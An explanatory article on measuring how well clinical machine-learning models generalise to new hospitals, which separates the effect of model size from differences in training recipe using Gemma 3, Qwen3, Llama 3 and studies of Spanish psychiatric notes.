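# Model size and generalisation across clinical datasets: separating scale from continued training

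## What it means for a larger model to generalise more reliably

A machine-learning model generalises when it performs well on data that played no part in its training. In medicine, developers typically test this by training a model on the records, scans or tissue slides of one institution and running it on those of another. Scores usually fall. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes this fall as routine for models of patient records, and notes that some researchers no longer consider testing within one institution sufficient. Studies that compare several models often add that the larger ones hold up better. This claim can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

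### Parameters, tokens and training

A neural network turns its input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Size here means only the number of parameters, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the outputs closer to some target. In pretraining, the long first phase, a language model's target is the next token of a text. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and developers count their training text in tokens. Image models also go through pretraining, on large collections of pictures. A checkpoint is the set of parameters saved at one point in training, and a released model is one checkpoint.

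Continued training means resuming training from a checkpoint. It includes more pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples of a task, reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well) and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Medical adaptation is continued training on medical data. A model's training recipe is everything about how it was made except its size: the data, the number of tokens, the schedule, and any distillation or tuning. "Scale" is a looser term for size together with the data and computation that usually grow with it.

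Developers often release a model family, a set of models that share a name and design but come in several sizes or versions. The range of sizes is useful partly because institutions have different hardware. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, fine-tuned eleven open models on notes from a Colombian hospital. Most fitted on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but the largest needed four. An institution that must keep its records in-house may be able to run only the small models in a family, which often differ from the large ones in training recipe as well as size.

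### Why data from two hospitals differ

The wording of clinical notes varies. *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise*, a 2025 paper on colonoscopy reports, lists three ways of writing the same bowel-preparation score: "BBPS 3-3-2", "prep 332" and "3/3/2". Some hospitals use a different scale. The paper says that when a system that extracts clinical terms is moved from one institution to another, its F1 usually drops by 10 to 25 points. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1) that combines the share of the system's findings that are correct with the share of true findings it detects. Layout varies too. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (2023) names document titles and local templates as obstacles, and *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a study of two Mayo Clinic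 sites where the structure and meaning of notes changed with the record system.

Images vary because laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it on different machines, and radiology departments own different scanners. *SMI* (2026), which uses the multi-hospital intensive-care database eICU, describes hospitals that also differ in their patient populations, clinical practice and data collection.

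Differences in labelling are easier to overlook. Labels in medical datasets are often somebody's judgement, so if one hospital's pathologists label a borderline patch as tumour and another's do not, the same model output counts as correct at one hospital and wrong at the other. Frydman-Gani and colleagues had the same team of clinicians label the notes from both of their hospitals, which largely removes this difference. Most comparisons across public datasets lack this safeguard.

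An in-domain test uses new cases from the source that supplied the training data, while an external test uses data from a hospital, population or dataset that supplied no training data. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) used PathMNIST, a public set of small image patches cut from slides of colorectal tissue. PathMNIST splits its training and validation data by patch rather than by slide, so patches from the same slide appear in both, and the validation patches are not entirely new cases. A small image network trained on PathMNIST scored 99.7% on the validation patches and 91.1% on patches from other patients. The shared slides inflate the 99.7% by an unknown amount, so it can't be used to calculate a meaningful loss in accuracy, and the paper does not calculate one.

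In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out that a low external score may come from a flawed model or from patients the model was never designed for. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the records of the original patients, and used its reconstruction error on each external patient to measure how unfamiliar that patient was. They applied this method to predicting death after a heart-valve procedure in Dutch registry data. In several settings the model did poorly overall but as well as it had in-domain on some subgroups, while in others it did acceptably overall but badly on one subgroup. Two models tested on the same external patients face the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases, which is a reason to trust comparisons between models somewhat more than the size of any one model's drop in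 score.

### Four measures

Write I for a model's in-domain score and E for its score on an external test, or its mean score where there are several external tests. Higher is better for both. Four measures follow:

- External score: E.
- Transfer loss: I − E.
- Relative loss: (I − E) / I.
- Spread: the highest external score minus the lowest. The lowest by itself is the worst result.

In this invented example, a developer trains three models at hospital A to choose among several diagnoses, and tests them at hospitals B, C and D. Each score is a model's accuracy, the fraction of cases it gets right.

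| Model | A (in-domain) | B | C | D | External score | Transfer loss | Relative loss | Spread | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 12% | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Large | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 14% | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The small model is the most reliable of the three by transfer loss, but it is wrong more often than right in every external hospital. Its loss is small because a model that performs poorly to begin with has little performance to lose. A program that guesses at random among equally common answers would have no transfer loss at all. Relative loss partly corrects for this and ranks the medium model first. The large model has the best external score, but the medium model would serve the staff of hospital D better. A study could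 therefore accurately report any of the three as the best, depending on the measure it used.

Papers do not always specify which kind of loss they report. Pal (2023), in *CLIFT*, fine-tuned twelve models to answer questions about clinical notes and then evaluated them on five new test sets drawn from the hospital database MIMIC-III. All twelve lost accuracy. Pal gives the range of losses as 43.82% to 73.07%, but reports a loss of about 75% elsewhere and is inconsistent about whether the figures are percentages or points of F1. For the small model in the table, that would be the difference between 12 and 6.

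Pal also sets out why a measured loss is not purely an effect of the new hospital:

observed gap = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The adaptivity gap arises when developers have tuned a model to the original test set. The distribution gap comes from real differences between the two populations. The generalisation gap, in this usage, comes from chance variation in which cases entered each test set. For a model with an accuracy of 0.80, a test set of 300 cases gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between models that people argue about.

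Sinhal and colleagues report results on which the measures disagree. They tested Gemma 3 27B, a general model, and MedGemma 27B, a medically adapted version of the same size, on sorting patches into nine tissue types without any training on the task. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 40.6% on the first collection of patches to 35.2% on the second, and Gemma's fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Gemma therefore has the smaller transfer loss (4.5 points against 5.4) and a slightly smaller relative loss (12.8% against 13.3%), but MedGemma has the higher external score.

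A fifth measure, accuracy above a baseline that always names the most common tissue, again favours MedGemma. That baseline would be right 14.3% of the time on the first collection and 18.6% on the second. MedGemma kept 63% of its margin over the baseline, and Gemma kept 58%. The comparison shows that the choice of measure can change which model ranks higher, but it is limited as a study of transfer because neither model trained on either collection and the two collections share an institution in Heidelberg.

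Measuring the spread of a model's results and its worst result requires several external datasets, which many studies lack. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that predicted risks matched observed outcomes less closely as new groups of patients became less like the original group. One successful external test may therefore only mean that the second hospital resembled the first. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), a broad study of image models, found that results on other external datasets predicted performance on a new one better than any in-domain measure did.

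### Effective robustness

Stronger models start with higher scores, so their scores can fall further. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) handle this more carefully in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They start from two models much like those in the table, one that falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another that falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is better on the new data, but it was also better on the original data. They ask whether its external score is higher than we would expect from its in-domain score.

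To find out, they take many ordinary models and plot external accuracy against in-domain accuracy, on axes that stretch the regions near 0 and 1. The points fall close to a straight line. That line gives β(I), the external score to expect from a model with in-domain score I, and the effective robustness of a model is whatever it achieves beyond that:

ρ = E − β(I)

Suppose that in the invented example the line predicts 0.40, 0.70 and 0.83 for the small, medium and large models. Their effective robustness is then +0.04, +0.02 and −0.06. The weakest model again ranks first, this time because it exceeds a low prediction. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also warns that a model can have high effective robustness and still do badly on external data. The measure therefore supplements the external score but can't replace it.

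Taori and colleagues applied it to 204 models that classify everyday photographs. Most techniques intended to make models robust left them on the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that was unreliable, as one model trained on 300 million images landed slightly below the line. This exception concerns how a model is trained, not its size. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide a hint about size in *Accuracy on the Line*, for which they trained more than 3,000 models. On a standard set of small photographs, changing a model's size moved it along the line and not off it. If medicine worked the same way, larger models would do better at a new hospital only because they do better at the old one.

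The linear relationship between in-domain and external accuracy may not hold in medicine. Miller and colleagues found no clean line on some datasets, including Camelyon17, which consists of breast-cancer tissue patches from several hospitals. The shift between hospitals comes largely from staining and imaging protocols. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95% at the unseen hospital. On the same dataset, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found classifiers that gained external accuracy while losing in-domain accuracy. Without a line there is no β, so effective robustness has no clear meaning.

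The measure also assumes that the models being compared share the same in-domain test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses models that don't, because they were trained on different data. Released language models are a difficult case because a model pretrained on web text has no in-domain hospital until someone fine-tunes it on one hospital's data.

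The best-known study of how effective robustness relates to language model size is now largely dated. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They adapted most of them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then measured F1 on fifteen other question-answering datasets, one of which used medical articles. To hold the pretraining text and architecture constant, they compared sizes within two old model families, BERT and GPT-2, and found that size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness.

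The null result for size rests on a single run of each fine-tuned model, though six repeat runs of another model, RoBERTa Large, differed very little. Among models fine-tuned on only a handful of examples in the form of a prompt, however, two with more than a billion parameters were more robust than the smaller ones, and Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible. The method of adaptation had a clearer effect. Models that answered with no fine-tuning were well above the line, and raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered the effective robustness of GPT models. The clinical models of 2026 are far larger than anything in the BERT and GPT-2 families, so the null result for size may not apply to them. The finding about fine-tuning is a reason to check how each model was adapted when comparing any two.

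### Three claims

"Larger models generalise more reliably" can mean that larger models score higher on every external dataset. This claim is the easiest to check because it needs no in-domain test. A single hospital where the larger model scores lower refutes it, as hospital D does in the invented example.

Generalising more reliably can also mean that larger models lose less performance when the data change, as Frydman-Gani and colleagues report for their two hospitals. Checking this requires an in-domain score on the same task and a definition of the loss. Neither claim implies the other. For example, one of Taori and colleagues' two illustrative models scores higher than the other on both tests but loses almost three times as much.

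The claim that a larger model generalises more reliably can also mean that its size is the reason. Scores alone cannot establish this, however many there are. If the larger model also saw more tokens, or was the teacher from which the smaller one was distilled, the comparison is confounded because it cannot separate the effect of size from that of the other difference. The direct remedy is to train models of different sizes on the same recipe. Even then, size may not have a single effect, because it can interact with other factors. For example, medical adaptation might help a large model at a new hospital and do nothing for a small one, in which case the effect of size would differ between the adapted models and the models they came from.

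## What changes besides size in released model families

Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B share a release date and most of their design, but Google DeepMind trained the larger model on 3.5 times as many tokens. A study that compares the two at a new hospital therefore compares different amounts of training data as well as different sizes. Developers' technical reports record many, but not all, such differences.

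### The training records

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) each describe the training of a whole model family. These families are old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still use them in medicine, as Sinhal and colleagues did with Gemma 3. In the table, T means trillion, and post-training is the developers' term for the continued training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

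| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Distillation in pretraining | Post-training | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0B | 2T | Yes | Distillation from a large teacher, then reinforcement learning | Which model was the teacher |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.3B | 4T | Yes | Same | Same |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2B | 12T | Yes | Same | Same |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.4B | 14T | Yes | Same | Same |
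| Qwen3, six dense models | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 36T each | None reported | Four stages for flagship models, distillation from larger models for smaller ones | Share of each kind of data |
| Qwen3, two mixture-of-experts models | 30B, 235B | 36T each | None reported | Same | Same |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 8B, 70B | About 15T | None reported | Fine-tuning and preference training, with help from the 405B model | Exact token counts |
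| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | None reported | Fine-tuning and preference training | Names of the data sources |

Larger Gemma 3 models were trained on more tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. (For Meta's 405B model, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reports.) By that rule, training Gemma 3 27B took about 22 times as much computation as training the 4B model, although it has only 6.4 times as many parameters.

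The 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models share a single image encoder of 417 million parameters, which Google DeepMind kept frozen while it trained the language models. So given a chest X-ray, the 27B model starts from the same encoded image as the 4B model, and any advantage must come from how its language model processes that image. The 1B model has no image encoder.

Qwen3 models come much closer to differing only in size, at least before post-training. The Qwen team trained every size on over 30T tokens of general text, then on about 5T with more science, code and reasoning, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. From smallest to largest, the pretrained dense models scored 24.7, 36.8, 50.6, 56.7, 61.0 and 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, which is good evidence that size helps on this exam. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8B model scored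 44.4 and the 14B model 39.9, but GPQA is a small test, so the reversal may be chance.

Even these models were trained with different settings, and probably should have been. The Qwen team predicted the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch size for each model. Meta lowered its peak learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8B model to 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the 405B model. Using a single learning rate could put some sizes at a disadvantage, so "the same recipe" has to allow settings that differ by size, as long as developers choose them by the same method.

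A model's parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. It was pretrained on the same data as the dense 14B and 32B models, and scored 61.5 on MMLU-Pro, close to the 14B model and four points below the 32B model. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on whether a chart places it at 30B or 3B.

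### The same size, released again

Developers sometimes release a second model of the same size. Meta released Llama 3 at 8B and 70B in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 at the same sizes in July with support for more languages and longer documents. Llama 3.3 is also a 70B model, so if it beats Llama 3.1 70B on a clinical dataset, the number of parameters cannot be the reason.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 58.0 on MMLU-Pro and 41.7 on GPQA for the original Qwen3 4B, and 63.4 and 39.3 for the original 8B. A later 4B release, labelled 2507, scored 69.6 and 62.0. Doubling the size raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5.4 points and lowered the GPQA score by 2.4, while the new release at the same size raised both scores, by 11.6 and 20.3 points. A study that compared the later 4B model with the original 8B would find the smaller model better on both exams.

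These are the developer's own benchmarks, and developers can aim new training at the abilities that benchmarks test. Pal's adaptivity gap is a reason to expect smaller gains on notes from an unfamiliar hospital. The same caution applies to benchmark gains from size, because developers also use benchmarks to choose recipes for their large models.

Gemma allows a comparison of the two kinds of change side by side. Gemma 2, the previous generation, also had a 27B model.

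| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gain from new generation at 27B | Gain from 4B to 27B in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.6 | 89.0 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.9 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The new generation mattered more for mathematics, and the move from 4B to 27B mattered more for factual recall. Neither column isolates one cause. Google DeepMind changed the architecture and the pretraining data between generations, although it credits the new post-training recipe in particular for the gains in mathematics. The last column, which compares the two sizes, also includes the effect of the extra 10T tokens. Still, the contrast suggests that the importance of size could differ between a clinical task that depends on recalling facts and one that depends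 on working through a problem.

Google DeepMind describes the new 4B model as competitive with the old 27B model, which is generous given that the 4B model was ahead on three of their nine shared benchmarks and behind on six. The Qwen team makes a similar but better-supported claim about its pretrained models. Qwen3 32B beat Qwen2.5 72B, from the previous generation, on 10 of 15 benchmarks. Qwen3 was pretrained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5.

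### Small models taught by large ones

Distillation makes the scores of two sizes depend on each other. The student learns to match the probabilities that its teacher gives to many possible next tokens, instead of only predicting the one that actually came next. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that the student minimises:

Σₓ −P_T(x | context) · log P_S(x | context)

Here P_T is the teacher's probability for token x and P_S is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a note reads "started on 5 mg of" and the next word is "warfarin". Ordinary training rewards only "warfarin". If the teacher gives "warfarin" 60% and "apixaban" 30%, the student also learns that "apixaban" was plausible. Gemma 3's students were trained on up to 256 of the teacher's probabilities at each position, sampled from a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

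Some models learn from larger models in their own family. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study of 3D printing defects that used Llama 3.2 1B, describes this model as having learned in pretraining from the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Comparing Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 70B therefore means comparing a student model with one of its teachers. If the 70B model misreads a hospital's abbreviations, the 1B model may have learned the same mistake. The smaller DINOv3 image encoders also learned from a larger one.

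After pretraining, the Qwen team trained its flagship Qwen3 models in four stages: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuning that combined answers with and without visible reasoning, and broader reinforcement learning. It distilled the smaller models from larger ones instead, which took a tenth of the computing time and, according to the team, gave better results than reinforcement learning would have. A small Qwen3 model is therefore probably better than it would have been with the flagship models' training.

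The benefit of a large teacher is harder to estimate. Google DeepMind found that a small teacher gave a student better results in short training runs, while a large teacher did so in long ones. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a teacher weaker than its student can still help, and that larger teachers do not always produce better students. In a run of 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters gave better benchmark results than one with 8 billion. Gemma 3's shortest pretraining run was almost seven times as long, so the two findings may be compatible. Either way, knowing from a technical report that a small model had a large teacher is not enough for a clinical researcher to work out how many points to subtract from its score.

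### Two equations, three unknowns

Write a model's score on some clinical dataset as

S = f(N, D, L)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the pretraining data and L is all later training. A researcher who tests two released models observes two values of S and wants to know what N contributed.

Even a very generous set of assumptions leaves this question open. Assume that the three contributions simply add up, that each doubling of parameters is worth a points, that each doubling of pretraining tokens is worth b points, and that each stage of later training is worth c points. Assume also that a 1B model trained on 2T tokens with no later training scores exactly what guessing would. A developer now releases two models:

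- The small model has 4B parameters, 4T tokens and one stage of later training. It scores 30 points above guessing.
- The large model has 32B parameters, 16T tokens and two stages of later training. It scores 70 points above guessing.

Counting doublings from the 1B model gives

2a + b + c = 30
5a + 3b + 2c = 70

There are three unknowns and only two equations. Any value of a from 0 to 10 fits perfectly, with b = 10 − a and c = 20 − a. Three of the solutions are:

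| a (parameters) | b (tokens) | c (later training) | Part of the 40-point gap due to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 points |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 points |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | None |

These scores are consistent with size explaining most of the gap and with size explaining none of it. More test cases would not help, because they would only measure the 30 and the 70 more precisely.

It is natural to think that more sizes would settle the matter, and if a, b and c really were constants, a third model with a suitably different mix of ingredients would do it. But later training does not come in identical stages. One model's later training may be distillation from a flagship, and another's may be four rounds of something else. It is more realistic to write the score of model i as

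S_i = g(N_i) + r_i

where g is the effect of size and r_i is the contribution of that model's own recipe. Pick any g at all, including one on which size does nothing. Setting r_i = S_i − g(N_i) then reproduces every score exactly. Each new size brings one more equation and one more unknown, so ten sizes with ten recipes leave the question as open as two do. A smooth rise in scores from the smallest model to the largest does not help either, since recipes can also improve steadily with size.

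If all the models share one recipe, r_i is the same for each and cancels when we subtract one score from another. This is why the pretrained Qwen3 models are more informative than the finished ones. If recipes differ only in the number of tokens, the comparison could work in principle, but only if tokens and parameters vary independently. They hardly do in Gemma 3, where the correlation between log parameters and log tokens across the four sizes is 0.98.

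The effect of size may also depend on how the models were trained. Meta tested annealing, a last phase of pretraining in which the learning rate falls towards zero, on small amounts of high-quality mathematical data. Annealing improved Llama 3 8B by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, but made a negligible difference to the 405B model. In these general language models, the larger model's advantage therefore depends on whether both models were annealed, so there is no single effect of size to estimate.

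### Which way each difference pushes

Training the larger models in a family on more tokens inflates the apparent effect of size, because part of their lead comes from the extra data, though how much may be unclear. Gemma 3 has this problem. Llama 3.1 largely avoids it because Meta trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal.

Distillation into the small model has the opposite effect, because it raises the lower of the two scores and makes size look less important than it is. The same happens when Meta uses its flagship to improve the smaller Llama models, and when annealing helps the 8B model but not the 405B model. In Gemma 3, all four models were trained with distillation, so it would distort the comparison only if some sizes benefited more than others, and it is not obvious which benefited most.

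If every known difference other than size favours the small model, the large model's lead is a conservative estimate of the effect of size. A researcher could make that argument about finished Qwen3 models from the same release. The argument fails for Gemma 3 because the large model was trained on more tokens while distillation may favour the small one, so the net effect could go either way. When one model is newer, its more recent training can outweigh all other differences, as with the two Qwen3 4B releases.

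The points above concern scores, but a confound may affect transfer loss differently. If extra tokens raise a model's in-domain and external scores by the same amount, transfer loss doesn't change. If they help only on unfamiliar notes, transfer loss falls, and the larger model looks more robust for a reason unrelated to its parameter count. Awadalla and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples lowered effective robustness, which shows that later training can also widen the gap between the two scores.

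### Three sizes on series of medical images

In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 4B, 9B and 27B parameter models from the 2026 Qwen3.5 family, but they still could not tell what size contributed. Each model had to answer questions about a series of medical images by drawing a box around the right region, such as a nodule present in one scan and absent from another. The test set was the 9,630 questions of MedSG-Bench, a benchmark that covers eight tasks and ten types of imaging. The training examples came from the same benchmark, so this is an in-domain test.

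Their main score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover, averaged across questions and given as a percentage. The three models scored 74.96, 76.60 and 77.24, in order of size. By themselves, these scores suggest that the differences come from size alone.

The fine-tuning schedules were not the same, however:

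| | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned passes through the data | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Warmup (share of training spent raising the learning rate) | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Step at which the team took the final model | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Validation loss at that step (lower is better) | 0.2787 | 0.2633 | 0.3644 |
| mIoU | 74.96 | 76.60 | 77.24 |

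The 27B model had the highest score but also the worst validation loss, so Dukre and colleagues do not attribute its result to size alone. They say that separating the effect of size from that of continued training would require a matched schedule.

Each step used 64 examples, so by the chosen steps the three models had processed about 128,000, 160,000 and 288,000 examples. The 27B model had processed 2.25 times as many examples as the 4B model, which would tend to inflate the larger model's score. However, it had completed fewer than two of its six planned passes. Because the learning rate falls gradually over the whole schedule, the 27B model had gone through less of that fall than the other two, which may have lowered its score.

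The 4B and 9B models had the same listed settings, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing 9B with 27B. The score rises by 1.64 points from 4B to 9B, or 1.40 points per doubling of size, but by only 0.40 points per doubling from 9B to 27B. Size may matter less and less on this task. Alternatively, every doubling may be worth 1.40 points, in which case the 27B model should have reached about 78.8 and its different schedule lowered its score by 1.6 points. Or the different schedule may have produced the gain while the extra parameters did nothing. The three scores are consistent with all three explanations, and with one training run per size, the differences could also be due to chance.

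The average also hides gains on some tasks and losses on others. Between 9B and 27B, the score rose by 4.3 points on matching a structure across different views and by 2.1 on tracking it through successive slices. It fell by about 2 points on each of the two tasks that involve finding a difference between scans, so the larger model would have looked worse if only those two had been tested.

In this study, a large teacher model from the same family, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the explanations on which the 4B, 9B and 27B models all trained. Using the same explanations does not favour one size by design, but a small model may gain more or less from them than a large one. Any differences in how the Qwen team originally trained the three models could also affect the comparison.

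Training on explanations made a larger difference than the whole range of model sizes. When Dukre and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B model on the answers alone, it scored 71.39, 3.56 points below the 4B model that learned from explanations. The gap between 4B and 27B is 2.28 points. The two 4B runs also differed in effective batch size, optimiser implementation and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint, so the explanations may not account for all of the 3.56 points.

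## Language models moved from one hospital to another

Frydman-Gani and colleagues fine-tuned eleven released models on notes from the same hospital, which removed one difference between the models. They then tested each model on new notes from that hospital and on notes from another. The study was published in 2026, but all eleven models date from January 2025 or earlier. A 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Phenotype Extraction from Electronic Health Records*, gave the same range of transfer losses.

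### Eleven models at two hospitals

The training notes come from the Clínica San Juan de Dios in Manizales and the external notes from the Hospital Mental de Antioquia. Both are psychiatric hospitals in Colombia where clinicians write in Spanish. A model had to read a document, usually a section of a patient's note, and list every psychiatric concept in it, such as guilt, delusions or aggression. A mention counted even if the note said the patient did not have the symptom. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist marked the correct answers.

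Each model was trained on 1,477 documents from Manizales and tested on another 358 from Manizales and 309 from Antioquia. The comparison covers the 97 concepts that occur at least three times in both test sets. The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each concept, so a rare symptom counts as much as a common one. The last two columns of the table show how much the two components of F1 fell: recall (the share of true mentions found) and precision (the share of findings that are correct).

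| Model | Manizales | Antioquia | Transfer loss | Fall in recall | Fall in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Aya 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
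| Aya 35B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Within each family, the score in Antioquia never falls as model size increases, and the largest model has a smaller transfer loss than the smallest. But a smaller transfer loss can partly reflect a lower score in Manizales. Llama 70B's transfer loss is 0.09 smaller than Llama 8B's, with 0.07 coming from its higher score in Antioquia and 0.02 from its slightly lower score in Manizales.

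Qwen 32B beat Qwen 14B at both hospitals, but its average F1 fell more from Manizales to Antioquia because its lead was larger in Manizales. The difference between the two drops is only 0.03 and could be chance. F1 in Antioquia varies so much between concepts that an average over 97 of them has a standard error of about 0.02, although testing both models on the same concepts cancels some of that noise. The two drops are 0.05 and 0.06 in micro-F1, which pools all mentions and so gives common concepts more weight.

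Starting scores alone do not explain why the large models lost less. Llama 8B, Aya 8B and Mixtral all scored 0.83 in Manizales, but 0.70, 0.74 and 0.81 respectively in Antioquia. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between size and score is about 0.40 in Manizales and 0.83 in Antioquia, so size predicts a fine-tuned model's score only weakly in Manizales but much better in Antioquia. This differs from the result on small photographs, where changing a model's size moved it along the line relating in-domain to external accuracy.

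### Missed mentions

Most of the drop came from recall. Precision fell by 0.02 to 0.07, while recall fell by anything from 0.01 to 0.18. Qwen 7B had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.76 in Manizales, and 0.82 and 0.58 in Antioquia. Since F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, we can change one at a time:

- With both values from Manizales, F1 is 0.82.
- With only the precision from Antioquia, it is 0.79.
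- With only the recall from Antioquia, it is 0.70.

These figures only approximate macro-F1, because they use average precision and recall, but they show that recall matters much more than precision. In Antioquia, Qwen 7B was still usually right when it reported a concept, but it missed an average of 42% of each concept's mentions.

The most likely reason is unfamiliar wording. *Leveraging Natural Language Processing for Psychiatric Phenotyping from Spanish Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes an earlier, rule-based system from the same research group, built and tested on notes from the same two hospitals. A version developed on Manizales notes had an F1 of 0.85 there and 0.77 in Antioquia. Combining the rules from both hospitals improved overall recall without significantly reducing precision, as we would expect if each hospital has phrases that the other rarely uses.

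The rule-based system scored 0.77 in Antioquia, the same as Llama 70B, Qwen 14B and Mistral Nemo, and higher than every 7B or 8B language model. The comparison is rough because the set of concepts was different, but it suggests that the small language models transferred poorly even compared with a much simpler method.

A larger model may recognise more unfamiliar phrases because its extra parameters store more synonyms, or because it was pretrained on more Spanish text. The recall figures fit both explanations.

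### Eleven models or four families

Frydman-Gani and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.91 between size and loss (P < .001). The coefficient compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The rounded losses in the table give −0.93 for the eleven models, and −0.91 if we add Mistral-small-psych, a twelfth model that the team fine-tuned on artificial notes.

The correlation depends partly on how we count the parameters of Mixtral, the model with the smallest loss. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion for each token. Ranking it by the 13 billion changes ρ from −0.93 to −0.80. The correlation is still strong, but Mixtral then counts as a mid-sized model that transferred better than all the large ones.

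The p-value is less convincing than the correlation. It is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if size and loss were unrelated and each model were an independent case. But the eleven models come from only four families. The three Qwen models, for instance, share a developer, a design and probably much of their pretraining data. If that data contained little clinical Spanish, all three would perform worse, and counting them as three independent cases would overstate the evidence.

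A more cautious approach is to count each family once and ask whether its largest model lost less than its smallest. All four say yes:

| Family | Smallest model's loss | Largest model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Aya | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.02 |

If size made no difference, each family would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all four favour the larger model would be

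(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 0.06

This is a one-sided sign test. A two-sided test, which would also count four results in favour of the smaller model, gives 1/8. Four families cannot produce a smaller p-value on either test. A fifth family that also favoured the larger model would lower the one-sided value to 1/32.

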